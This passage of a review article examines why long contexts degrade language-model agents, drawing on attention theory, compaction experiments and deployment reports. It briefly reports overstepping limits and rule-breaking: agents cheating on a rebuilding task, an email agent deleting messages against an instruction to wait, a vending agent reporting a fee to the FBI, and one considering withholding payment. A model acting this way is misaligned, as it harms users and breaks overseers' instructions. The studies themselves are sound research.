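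Every model had runs that went wrong, often from the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. It treated the resulting error as a crisis instead of waiting a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. These runs look very much like self-conditioning, although nobody tested what would have happened with a corrected history. A few agents recovered and started selling again.

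Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents failed when their memory filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full by day 51, but it kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, which was 24 days before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. The researchers take this as evidence that growing input length can't fully explain the failures.

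The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled, the correlation is 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove that a full memory causes failure, since the dates when memory fills and sales stop both depend on how quickly a model moves through the simulated days. The order of events is more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro failed before their memory was full, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context stopped growing long before its sales ended. But once its context stopped growing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also losing its oldest messages, so a missing fact could have contributed to its failure.

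Length still seemed to matter when the researchers varied it directly. They ran GPT-4o mini with a memory of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. This is weak evidence at most, because each setting had only five runs and the results were very uneven.

Current models can run the business for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. In a 2026 talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. In a version where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 a year in the solo version.

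A low balance may no longer mean an agent has lost track of its task. Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than the older Opus 4.7, and Petersson links this to Anthropic's removal of training meant to develop business skills. Profits can also come from conduct that a real business wouldn't want. In one run, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding payment from a customer because the customer was only simulated. A shop that tested its assistant on invented customers might therefore see refund decisions the assistant wouldn't make with real ones.

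## Theory and studies of model internals: why more context changes the result

The experiments so far mostly show when results change, but research on how models work offers several explanations for why. The relevant text may lose influence as other text accumulates, end up in a position that the model uses poorly, or compete with similar text. Added text may also make a different kind of reply more likely, even if the model can still use everything in its context.

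### How attention divides its weight

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In every layer, attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer computes three shorter lists for each token: a query, which represents the information that would be useful at that point, a key, which represents the information the token offers, and a value, which holds the information itself. To update a token, the model compares its query with the key of every token so far, and each comparison produces a score s. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

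w<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>s<sub>N</sub></sup>).

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of all the values. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, which have different learned queries and keys.

Because the weights add up to one, every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one token contains the answer to the blender question, and that its score exceeds the scores of the N − 1 other tokens, which are all equal, by d. Its weight is then

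w = e<sup>d</sup> / (e<sup>d</sup> + N − 1).

If d is 10, e<sup>d</sup> is about 22,000. The relevant token gets a weight of 0.96 in a context of 1,000 tokens, 0.18 at 100,000 and 0.02 at a million, although neither the token nor its score has changed. This effect is called dilution. To keep half of the weight, the token needs a lead of

d = ln(N − 1),

which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens, 11.5 at 100,000 and 13.8 at a million. The required lead thus grows with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

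A model could keep its attention focused as the context grows by making its attention scores more extreme. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) identifies the logarithm of the context length as the rate of increase that keeps attention on a roughly fixed number of tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so the score lead that relevant tokens need over irrelevant ones no longer depends on context length.

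The example is much simpler than a real model, which has many heads and layers, and one head may pick up a token that another misses. Training can also teach a model to give irrelevant text very low scores. If the lead were 20 instead of 10, the relevant token would keep 99.8% of the weight even at a million tokens. The formula shows that dilution can happen, but how much it matters has to be measured.

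### Measurements inside models

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick the one relevant document from a collection in its context. On web search questions, it picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, but only 0.2% of the time from 10,000 (about a million tokens). In the layer where the model begins to select an answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1%. The total size of that output shrank by only about a third, so the layer was still passing on plenty of information, nearly all of it from the wrong documents.

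With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer scored the right document highest for 33% of the questions, but the heads' combined scores put it first for only 6%.

Gollapudi and colleagues then built a version whose scores grow with the logarithm of the number of documents, as the formula suggests. Its accuracy with 10,000 documents was about 17%, which is good evidence that dilution caused part of the failure. But most of the decline must have another cause. A conventional search program compares the question with each document separately, so dilution can't affect it, yet its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. The larger collections contained more documents that resembled the right one, which made the task itself harder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, so these similar documents may explain most of its decline too.

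The entropy of attention also measures dilution. It equals the logarithm of N when attention falls evenly on N tokens. In one model tested in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. Those values match attention spread evenly over about 85 and 1,180 tokens, so attention spread out faster than the text grew. Sharpening the attention scores recovered much of the lost accuracy.

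Dilution isn't always harmful, though. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) asked small open models to recall a sentence like "The secret code of the river is 4821" from a context padded with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, presumably because it had learned to give such padding very low scores.

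Liu also casts doubt on the masking experiment by Du and colleagues, in which accuracy fell even though masking kept the models from attending to the padding. When Liu masked the random numbers, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell to 52%, although the same numbers had not lowered accuracy when unmasked. Masking leaves a long gap in the positions of the remaining tokens. Such gaps don't occur in training, so the gap may cause the loss, though length may still matter for harder tasks. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of visible blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Blank space is evidently not neutral for this model, which also makes Du and colleagues' tests with blank space harder to interpret.

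Dilution should also weaken a system prompt over a conversation, because the prompt stays the same length while everything after it grows. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small models two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written text, and compared the models' internal states. Since the later text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference after t tokens was roughly proportional to

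t<sup>−α</sup>, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7.

If α is 0.6, the trace of the prompt falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the text after it becomes ten times as long, so most of the fading happens early.

A model may still follow a prompt whose trace has faded. But Xiang also found that artificially increasing attention to the prompt made models follow its instructions better, which suggests that the fading does affect behaviour. The extra attention also led models to repeat the instructions in their replies. All of these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts were at most about 2,000 tokens long.

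### Why position matters

Chat models process text in one direction, so the processing of each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this restriction alone biases models towards the start of a text, and that the bias grows with more layers.

Suppose each token in a four-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the fourth token has drawn a quarter of its information from each of the four. In the second layer, it draws on tokens that already contain information from the first token, so its information now comes 52% from the first token, 27% from the second, 15% from the third and 6% from itself. With enough layers, the first token's share approaches 100%.

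Attention scores don't by themselves depend on word order, so developers add information about each token's position. Common methods of doing this, known as position encoding, lower the scores of distant tokens, which favours recent text. Wu and colleagues found that a stronger distance penalty shifts a model's preference towards recent text, while additional layers shift it back towards the beginning.

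Their theory doesn't explain why models often use the end of a text well too. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections, which the earlier theory left out. With a residual connection, a layer adds to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them, so the last token keeps much of its own information. Tokens in the middle have neither this advantage nor the one the first tokens have. Chowdhury found the pattern in a model with random parameters, before any training, and it persisted in the trained model. However, the study measured how strongly each position can affect the output, not how often the model answers correctly.

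Training data also matters. When Wu and colleagues trained very small networks on a look-up task, the weak middle appeared only if the training examples favoured the first and last positions. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the well-known 2023 experiment, similarly attributes the weakness to a mix of training tasks, some of which need information from far back and others from near the end. A model's design may create the bias, and its training may then strengthen or weaken it. This could be why Chroma found no notable effect of position in the models it tested in 2025.

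Models also get less training on long texts. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, note that a long context requires a model to distinguish positions it rarely or never encountered in training. The model that Gollapudi and colleagues built had trained on collections of 256 documents, so 10,000 documents was about forty times as many as in training. MSA-4B, a model trained specifically for long inputs, still picked the right document from 10,000 16.0% of the time. But MSA-4B is about seven times larger than Gollapudi and colleagues' model, so the comparison can't show how much the training helped.

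### Interference from similar or outdated text

In the dilution formula, a competing token that scores as high as the relevant token takes as much weight as 22,000 ordinary tokens. Adding one to a context of 1,000 tokens would cut the relevant token's weight from 0.96 to 0.49. If the shop's return period has changed and the old figure is still in the context, that figure could draw as much attention as 55 pages of unrelated text.

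More competitors also make it likelier that one of them scores unusually high. Ghaffari and colleagues calculate that if the scores of N competitors vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the relevant item needs a lead of at least about

σ√(2 ln N).

Here N is the number of items similar enough to compete, so a long context with few such items may be safer than a short one with many.

Psychologists call it proactive interference when something learned earlier disrupts the recall of something newer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it. A model read a stream of updates, with 3 to 400 for each of 46 categories such as "visual art" or "landform", and then had to give the latest value for each category. Each doubling of the number of updates per category lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most errors were earlier values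 from the right category. Telling the models to disregard the old values helped only slightly.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the text the same length and changed only the number of categories in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked about two categories and less than 5% correct when asked about all 46. Length therefore can't explain that drop. But the amount of outdated text also stayed the same, while the number of answers the model had to give increased, so the result may have more to do with instruction density than with interference.

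In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) compared old and new values more directly by giving 39 models the same kind of stream and asking for either the first or the latest value in each category. With 300 values per category, the models averaged about 25% correct on the first value and 3% on the latest. Every model did better overall with first values, but the gap varied widely. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on first values but ranked 35th on latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both.

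The latest values tend to come near the end of the text, where the position theories predict good recall, so poor recall from the middle can't explain these errors. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted outdated values better, while Chattaraj and Raj found no clear effect of size on recall of the latest value. Wang and Sun also found that models increasingly invented values as updates accumulated, but invented values made up less than 1% of errors in Chattaraj and Raj's study. Newer models may handle a few competing items better, since GPT-6 Astra did very well on MRCR with eight nearly identical items, though that is far fewer than 300.

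### Context as evidence

A model may remember an instruction perfectly and still change its behaviour because of what it has read since. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues, which depends on what kind of text it is. Everything in the context is evidence about that. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the process with Bayes' rule. For two possible kinds of text, A and B,

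P(A | context) / P(B | context) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(context | A) / P(context | B)].

Suppose the shop's system prompt makes the odds 99 to 1 that the text is a formal support conversation rather than a casual chat. The customer writes casually, and each of her messages is twice as likely in a casual chat as in a formal conversation. If the messages count as independent evidence, the probability of a casual chat rises from 1% to 14% after four messages, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. The assistant's tone would change slowly at first, then quickly, even though no single message was unusual.

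The 2025 paper reports S-shaped curves of this kind when researchers add more examples of a behaviour to a model's context. The researchers could also shift the curve by changing the model's activations directly, which acts like changing the starting odds. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) considers the simpler possibility that a model merely copies patterns from recent tokens. It also assumes that evidence adds up more slowly than the text grows, because successive passages tend to repeat each other. Ten messages in a real conversation would then change the odds less than ten independent messages would.

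The reading tests by Geng and colleagues give this account mixed support. Longer passages by conservative authors generally changed more of the models' stated views, as we would expect if evidence accumulates. With progressive authors, the changes tended to come early.

Some results suggest that models weigh evidence badly. *HugAgent* (2025) tests whether models can predict how a particular person's views will change. In two of its subject areas, a longer context made models more confident in wrong predictions. The study suggests that later, less relevant remarks diluted or outweighed the informative ones. A model that applied Bayes' rule correctly would give irrelevant remarks no weight.

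### How contradictions leave the choice to the model

Attention has no built-in rule that ranks one instruction above another. The shop's system prompt and the customer's messages go through the same calculation, so any priority for the shop's instructions has to come from training. That priority doesn't help when two of the shop's own instructions conflict. The model still has to reply, and each way of resolving the conflict has some probability.

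An evenly balanced conflict between instructions also makes replies more sensitive to other additions. Suppose a new instruction about gift cards happens to double the odds that the assistant keeps a reply short instead of quoting the full returns policy. If it previously kept replies short 99% of the time, the rate rises to 99.5%, which nobody would notice. If the rate was 50%, it rises to 67%. The shop might then blame the gift-card instruction for a problem that mostly comes from the older contradiction.

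Liu's largest drop in accuracy, from at least 97% to between 25% and 52%, came when the context also gave a different code for the same river. The models had no way to tell which code was correct, and an even guess between two codes would be right half the time. These figures therefore show the effect of a contradiction that no reader could resolve, and are weak evidence of how well the models search.

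The same problem affects the study's main evidence about attention. Across 126,473 trials, the share of attention on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how well each model did, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In contexts without a rival code, attention explained only 2% to 10%, so it mostly tracked the effect of the contradictions. Liu also didn't change attention to see whether the answers changed, so the study can't show that lost attention caused the errors.

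It is hard to predict which instruction a model will follow when two conflict. Chattaraj and Raj's results suggest that a model could follow an old rule instead of its replacement, but those results concern remembering a value, which is different from obeying a rule. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, models also differed in whether they followed the reversed goal.

### Comparing the causes by their predictions

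Each cause predicts a different pattern of errors, and each conflicts with at least one experiment if it is supposed to explain everything.

| Cause | What it predicts | Results that fit | Results that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Any added text does some harm, and sharper attention reduces it | Sharper scores recovered some accuracy for Gollapudi and colleagues | Neutral text did almost no harm in Liu's look-up task |
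| Position | Moving a passage changes the answer | Models used the middle of a text worst in the 2023 experiment | Chroma found no notable effect of position |
| Few long texts in training | Errors begin beyond the lengths that were common in training | Gollapudi and colleagues' model failed far beyond its training length | Llama 3.1 8B got much worse by 7,000 tokens, far below its limit of 128,000 |
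| Interference | Similar text does the most harm, and wrong answers come from it | Chroma's distractors lowered accuracy, and old values replaced new ones for Wang and Sun | Blank space lowered accuracy too |
| Context as evidence | Behaviour changes even when the model remembers the instruction | Models made more errors after a history of wrong answers than after a correct one | Qwen3 models in reasoning mode ignored a history of wrong answers |
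| Contradiction | One instruction fails repeatedly and recovers when its rival is gone | Vasileva's models tended to break the same side of an impossible pair | Harada and colleagues saw a decline without contradictions |

The drift in the conversation studies is hard to attribute to one cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews work that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds and suggested fading attention as a cause. Dongre and colleagues found that reminders reduce drift, which fits that explanation because a reminder puts the instruction close to the end of the context again. But a reminder is also new evidence about what kind of reply should follow, so it would help under either explanation. They also found that drift didn't grow steadily, which is harder to reconcile with fading attention, although Xiang's curve does flatten over time.

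Interference is the best-supported explanation for fact lookup, because changing the content of the added text affects results much more than changing its length. The evidence is weaker for reasoning tasks, where adding blank space can hurt performance in ways interference doesn't explain. Most of the internal measurements also come from models far smaller than the leading ones.

The shop can still test these causes by changing the text and counting wrong answers to the blender question. If the errors persist when the shop replaces the manual with unrelated text of the same length, length or dilution is a likely cause. If they disappear when the shop removes only the page on warranty repairs, interference is more likely. If the assistant can quote the returns rule correctly but still gives the customer a different answer, failure to find the rule doesn't fully explain the error. The shop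 should then look for a contradictory instruction or something in the conversation that changed the reply.

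## Experiments that shorten or reorganise the context

If an assistant's answers improve when someone removes material from its context, that material probably contributed to the drift. Experiments that shorten a context therefore test explanations of drift as well as remedies. Their results can be misleading, though, because a shorter context also gives an agent room to keep working, and the extra work alone might raise its score.

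### Search agents that give up early

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching for and reading pages. They tested four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The agents searched the live web in two benchmarks, BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, and a fixed collection of documents in the third, BrowseComp-Plus. Each agent could take up to 100 steps.

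The researchers recorded whether each agent gave up, answered while expressing doubt in its reasoning, answered confidently, or ran out of steps or context. Accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer. In most late failures, the agent gave up or gave a wrong answer it doubted, long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4% of Qwen's ended this way. These endings were also common among failed runs on questions the same model usually got right, so agents often stopped too early on questions they could have answered.

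Among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps were more likely to end this way. That doesn't prove that the record of failed searches causes this ending, since harder questions produce both more failed searches and more failures. But shortening the context had a far larger effect than telling agents to keep searching, up to twice per run, which barely changed GLM-4.7's rate on BrowseComp (from 58.2% to 57.8%).

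Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of shortening or reorganising the context. The table shows Qwen's results on BrowseComp. "Stopped early" covers both giving up and giving a doubtful wrong answer, and "unfinished" means that the agent never answered.

| Method | Correct | Tool calls per run | Stopped early | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
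| Summarise every 10 steps | 46.6% | 53.7 | 1.8% | 38.4% |
| Summarise when half of recent steps are fruitless | 45.8% | 53.4 | 4.6% | 37.0% |
| At 32,000 tokens, delete all tool results but the last | 44.6% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Delete tool results older than three steps | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| The same, plus a summary at 32,000 tokens | 48.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Give parts of the search to sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |

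A sub-agent works in a separate context and returns only a summary of what it found.

Every method raised accuracy and at least nearly doubled the number of tool calls. Xia and colleagues conclude that shortening the context works by making the agent search more. But the extra searching often didn't lead to a correct answer. Summarising at 32,000 tokens cut early stopping by 51 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only about 12 points, and most of the other runs ended without an answer.

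The researchers also tested extra effort without shortening the context. They ran each question up to eight times from the start, discarded runs that ended in doubt or giving up, and took the most common answer. They did the same with the shortening methods, using up to four runs. For the same number of tool calls, the best shortening method did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, but it had no clear advantage on xbench-DeepSearch, where agents stopped early less often. Extra effort alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gains on the first two benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because separate runs can't build on each other's findings.

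The best method also depended on the model. Sub-agents raised Qwen's average over the three benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%, the best result of the seven methods. They raised GLM-4.7's average from 51.8% to 57.5%, the worst result of the seven.

### When to summarise

Most agent software compacts the context when the window is nearly full or at fixed intervals. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that both triggers ignore what the agent is doing. By the time the window fills, old errors and abandoned ideas may have been misleading the agent for many steps. Compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a calculation and delete a partial result. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had verified several facts that identified a mushroom, but a scheduled summary deleted them and the agent then guessed the wrong mushroom.

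In one experiment, a small Qwen model summarised its work on competition mathematics up to 12 times per problem. Its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so 40.4% of these changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The model also made a new attempt after each summary, so the summaries may not have caused all of those losses.

Their alternative, SelfCompact, regularly prompts the model to complete a short checklist. In search tasks, the model should summarise only if it has finished its latest step, can reduce what matters to three to five facts, has made progress since the last summary, and isn't stuck. It must support its answers by quoting its own work. The table gives average accuracy on three search benchmarks and the cost per question.

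| Model | No summaries | Summary at 30% of the window | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

SelfCompact scored nearly 5 points higher than fixed summaries. It cost much less than using no summaries, but for two of the three models it cost more than fixed summaries. On mathematics, where both methods used about the same number of tokens, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's average from 40.1% to 47.3%.

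The checklist seems essential. When GLM-4.7-Flash could summarise at any point without a checklist, it scored 41.0%, no better than with fixed summaries. But the settings Li and colleagues list for this model are puzzling, because the checklist could trigger a summary only above 40,000 tokens, while the software forced one at 38,400. If those settings are correct, better timing can't explain this model's gain with the checklist.

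It is also unclear whether an agent should summarise its context when it is stuck. SelfCompact's search checklist blocks a summary at that point, because a record of dead ends helps the agent avoid repeating them. One method that Xia and colleagues tested summarised when searches were not making progress, and it worked about as well as summarising when the context reached a set length.

The timing of compaction may matter less for stronger models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs, and triggered compaction at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The trigger point made no measurable difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 38% on reproducing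 papers when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 60% when it compacted at 260,000 or later.

If a context of 380,000 tokens had seriously harmed the two newer models' performance, earlier compaction should have improved it, unless the information lost in the summaries cancelled the benefit. The study included only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed a small effect. Salle and colleagues add that losing context does less harm in these tasks because the agent saves its work in files and can reread them after a summary.

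### What summaries leave out

An agent can't recover a rule from its files if the rule was never in them. In the program-rebuilding task, the first message contained three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary omitted about one of these rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two, even though the agent had explicit instructions to keep constraints in its summaries. The agent writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule that disappears rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

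The task score wouldn't show this, because an agent that breaks the rules can still produce a working program. Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have caused them to start.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that people gave in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 19% of the instructions overall, but only 6.2% of those about what to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Unlike most requested features, an instruction not to touch a file leaves no trace in the code.

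Losing an instruction during compaction can have serious consequences. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-OSS-120B suggest which emails to delete from an inbox. The user told it not to act until instructed. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the rule survived.

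In a broader test, summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of such rules on average, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models, and they built many of their long histories by joining separate conversations, about 128 of them for ordinary chats. A model could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer applying. But the methods also did poorly on rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, where none kept more than 28.6%.

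For the shop, the risk of losing a rule during compaction depends on where the rule is written. Agent software usually restores the full system prompt afterwards, so the rule against promising refunds should remain. A customer's request not to cancel her order until she confirms appears only in the conversation, so a summary could omit it.

### Repeating instructions near the end

One remedy is to restate the rule after the summary. When Wang and colleagues did this in the inbox test, using the same summaries, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Even with the rule near the end of the context, the agent still broke it in about one session in eight. In at least one session, the summary had redescribed the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which contradicts an instruction to wait.

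They also automated the remedy. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting rule to a separate list, which the software adds after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. With the list, models asked to choose between an action that obeyed the rule and one that broke it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% without it. Choosing between two options is easier than managing an inbox, so these figures probably overstate how often an agent would obey the rules.

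Reading the messages took 0.03 to 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history, and took longest for chats with hundreds of user messages. The list also takes up space in every later request, and someone has to make sure it drops rules the user has withdrawn.

### Loading tools and documents only when needed

Developers can also keep material out of the context until the model needs it. In 2025, GitHub cut the default tools for Copilot, its coding assistant, in the VS Code editor from about 40 to 13 and put the rest in four groups that the model could open. On coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agents with the full set had success rates 2 to 5 percentage points lower than agents with the smaller set. Agents with the full set also ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and called tools they didn't need.

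GitHub also compared the two sets in live use, where users with the smaller set waited 190 milliseconds less for the first token and 400 milliseconds less for the complete response. GitHub reported no live success rates, so the evidence for better results comes only from its benchmarks.

Opening a group requires an extra request, prevents the provider from reusing some stored results, and adds a step where the agent can fail. When a user asked Copilot to fix a bug and merge the change, the model often opened several wrong groups before it found the merge tool. GitHub therefore added software that compares the user's request with the tool descriptions and loads the tools most likely to be needed in advance. With this software, the model had the right tool available 94.5% of the time in tests, compared with 69.0% for the fixed default list.

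Anthropic reports larger gains from a similar method, in which the model searches for tools and loads only those it needs. In its internal tests with large tool collections, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less because it was already more accurate with all the tools loaded. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool*, tool choice gets significantly worse at around 30 to 50 tools, so the method probably wouldn't help much with the shop's twelve.

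Caldwell and U (2026), in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*, report that loading tools on demand also saves tokens in live use, cutting the median user's total by about 18% with Anthropic's models. A later version with a better search method lowered the rate of user errors by 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second result compares two ways of finding tools, so it doesn't show how either compares with loading every tool at the start.

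The evidence for loading documents on demand is less encouraging. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. This made compaction reversible in principle, but it didn't improve results. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 38% to about 24%. An agent needs some sign that information is missing before it will search for it. The recitation method that Du and colleagues tested has a related weakness, since it fails when the model recites the wrong passages.

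### When a shorter context is safer

Removing text is safest when the model doesn't use it. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports that Copilot used to number every line of the files it read, although its editing tools no longer needed the numbers. Removing them lowered the cost per user by about 3% in a live experiment, with no detectable loss of quality.

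Cutting useful text can make an agent use more tokens and time overall. When GitHub tested a program that shortens command output, agents sometimes reopened the full output or ran the command again. They finished about as many tasks as without it, but used more tokens and took longer. GitHub now shortens only repetitive output, such as progress messages, and keeps the original for the agent to consult.

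Shortening instructions is riskier because a small change in wording can change what the agent does. GitHub had Copilot rewrite one of its own prompts to about half the length. The rewrite turned cautious advice about running several agents at once into a strict rule, and agents that could have worked in parallel began to run one after another. GitHub did not catch the problem in its first tests and discovered it through a live experiment.

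A long history can also contain work that the agent still needs, which may be why Mittal's models did worse with a shortened one. The shop could safely delete an old courier-tracking result, because the assistant can look it up again and the new result will be more accurate. It should also delete the old return period when the policy changes. But it should keep the customer's conditions word for word and a record of every refund issued or parcel sent. Without that record, the assistant may issue the same refund twice.

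## Reports from deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what to add to a model's context and tried to keep everything else the same. Developers of real products can seldom do this, because users write much of the context and the developers may change the prompt, the software and the model within a few weeks of each other. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published accounts of results that changed under these conditions.

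### Bing's limits on conversation length

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chat assistant in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), with each message the model received the user's question, the recent conversation, web search results and a system prompt.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suspected two causes. A very long session might confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes took on the tone of the person writing to it. The second cause fits the idea of context as evidence, since a series of hostile messages makes a hostile reply a more likely continuation. Microsoft didn't publish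 a test of either explanation.

In a second post with the same main title, Microsoft announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If a turn counts as two messages, 50 messages is 25 turns. The 1% figure therefore doesn't measure how many conversations reached 15 questions, where the problems began, or how many the new limit would cut short.

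After users asked for longer chats, Microsoft raised the limit within days to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. In *The new Bing and Edge*, the post announcing the increase, Microsoft attributed the original limit to "a handful of cases" and acknowledged that internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions. The company had opened the preview to outside users partly to find them.

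The limit then rose to 8 turns, as Neowin, a technology news site, reported, and later to 10. It rose to 15 when one of Bing's three modes got a larger context window, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. It reached 20 in mid-March and 30 on June 1, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*. It was still 30 in October, when some users wanted 40 or 50. Microsoft replied that nobody hits the limit, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023).

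The final limit was twice the length at which the trouble had begun, so Microsoft evidently thought Bing had become better at long conversations. It is unclear what caused any improvement. While raising the limit, Microsoft also let users choose between more precise and more creative replies, and changed behaviour that had made Bing seem defensive. It published no error rates for any step, so outsiders can't tell whether replies at turn 25 in June were as good as replies at turn 5 in February.

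Microsoft could test whole conversations by having a model play the user, following templates that experts had written. GPT-4 then labelled the results using guidelines that the team had refined against human labels. Microsoft gave this as an example of how it measured harmful content, which is a different problem from repetition or a change of tone. In April 2023, it was still evaluating other ways to deal with what it called "conversational drift".

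A limit on turns prevents late failures but doesn't make the model better at long conversations. It also makes users repeat whatever the model still needs to know. That may be acceptable for someone comparing hotels, but less so for the shop's customer, who would have to explain her return again.

### Safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations

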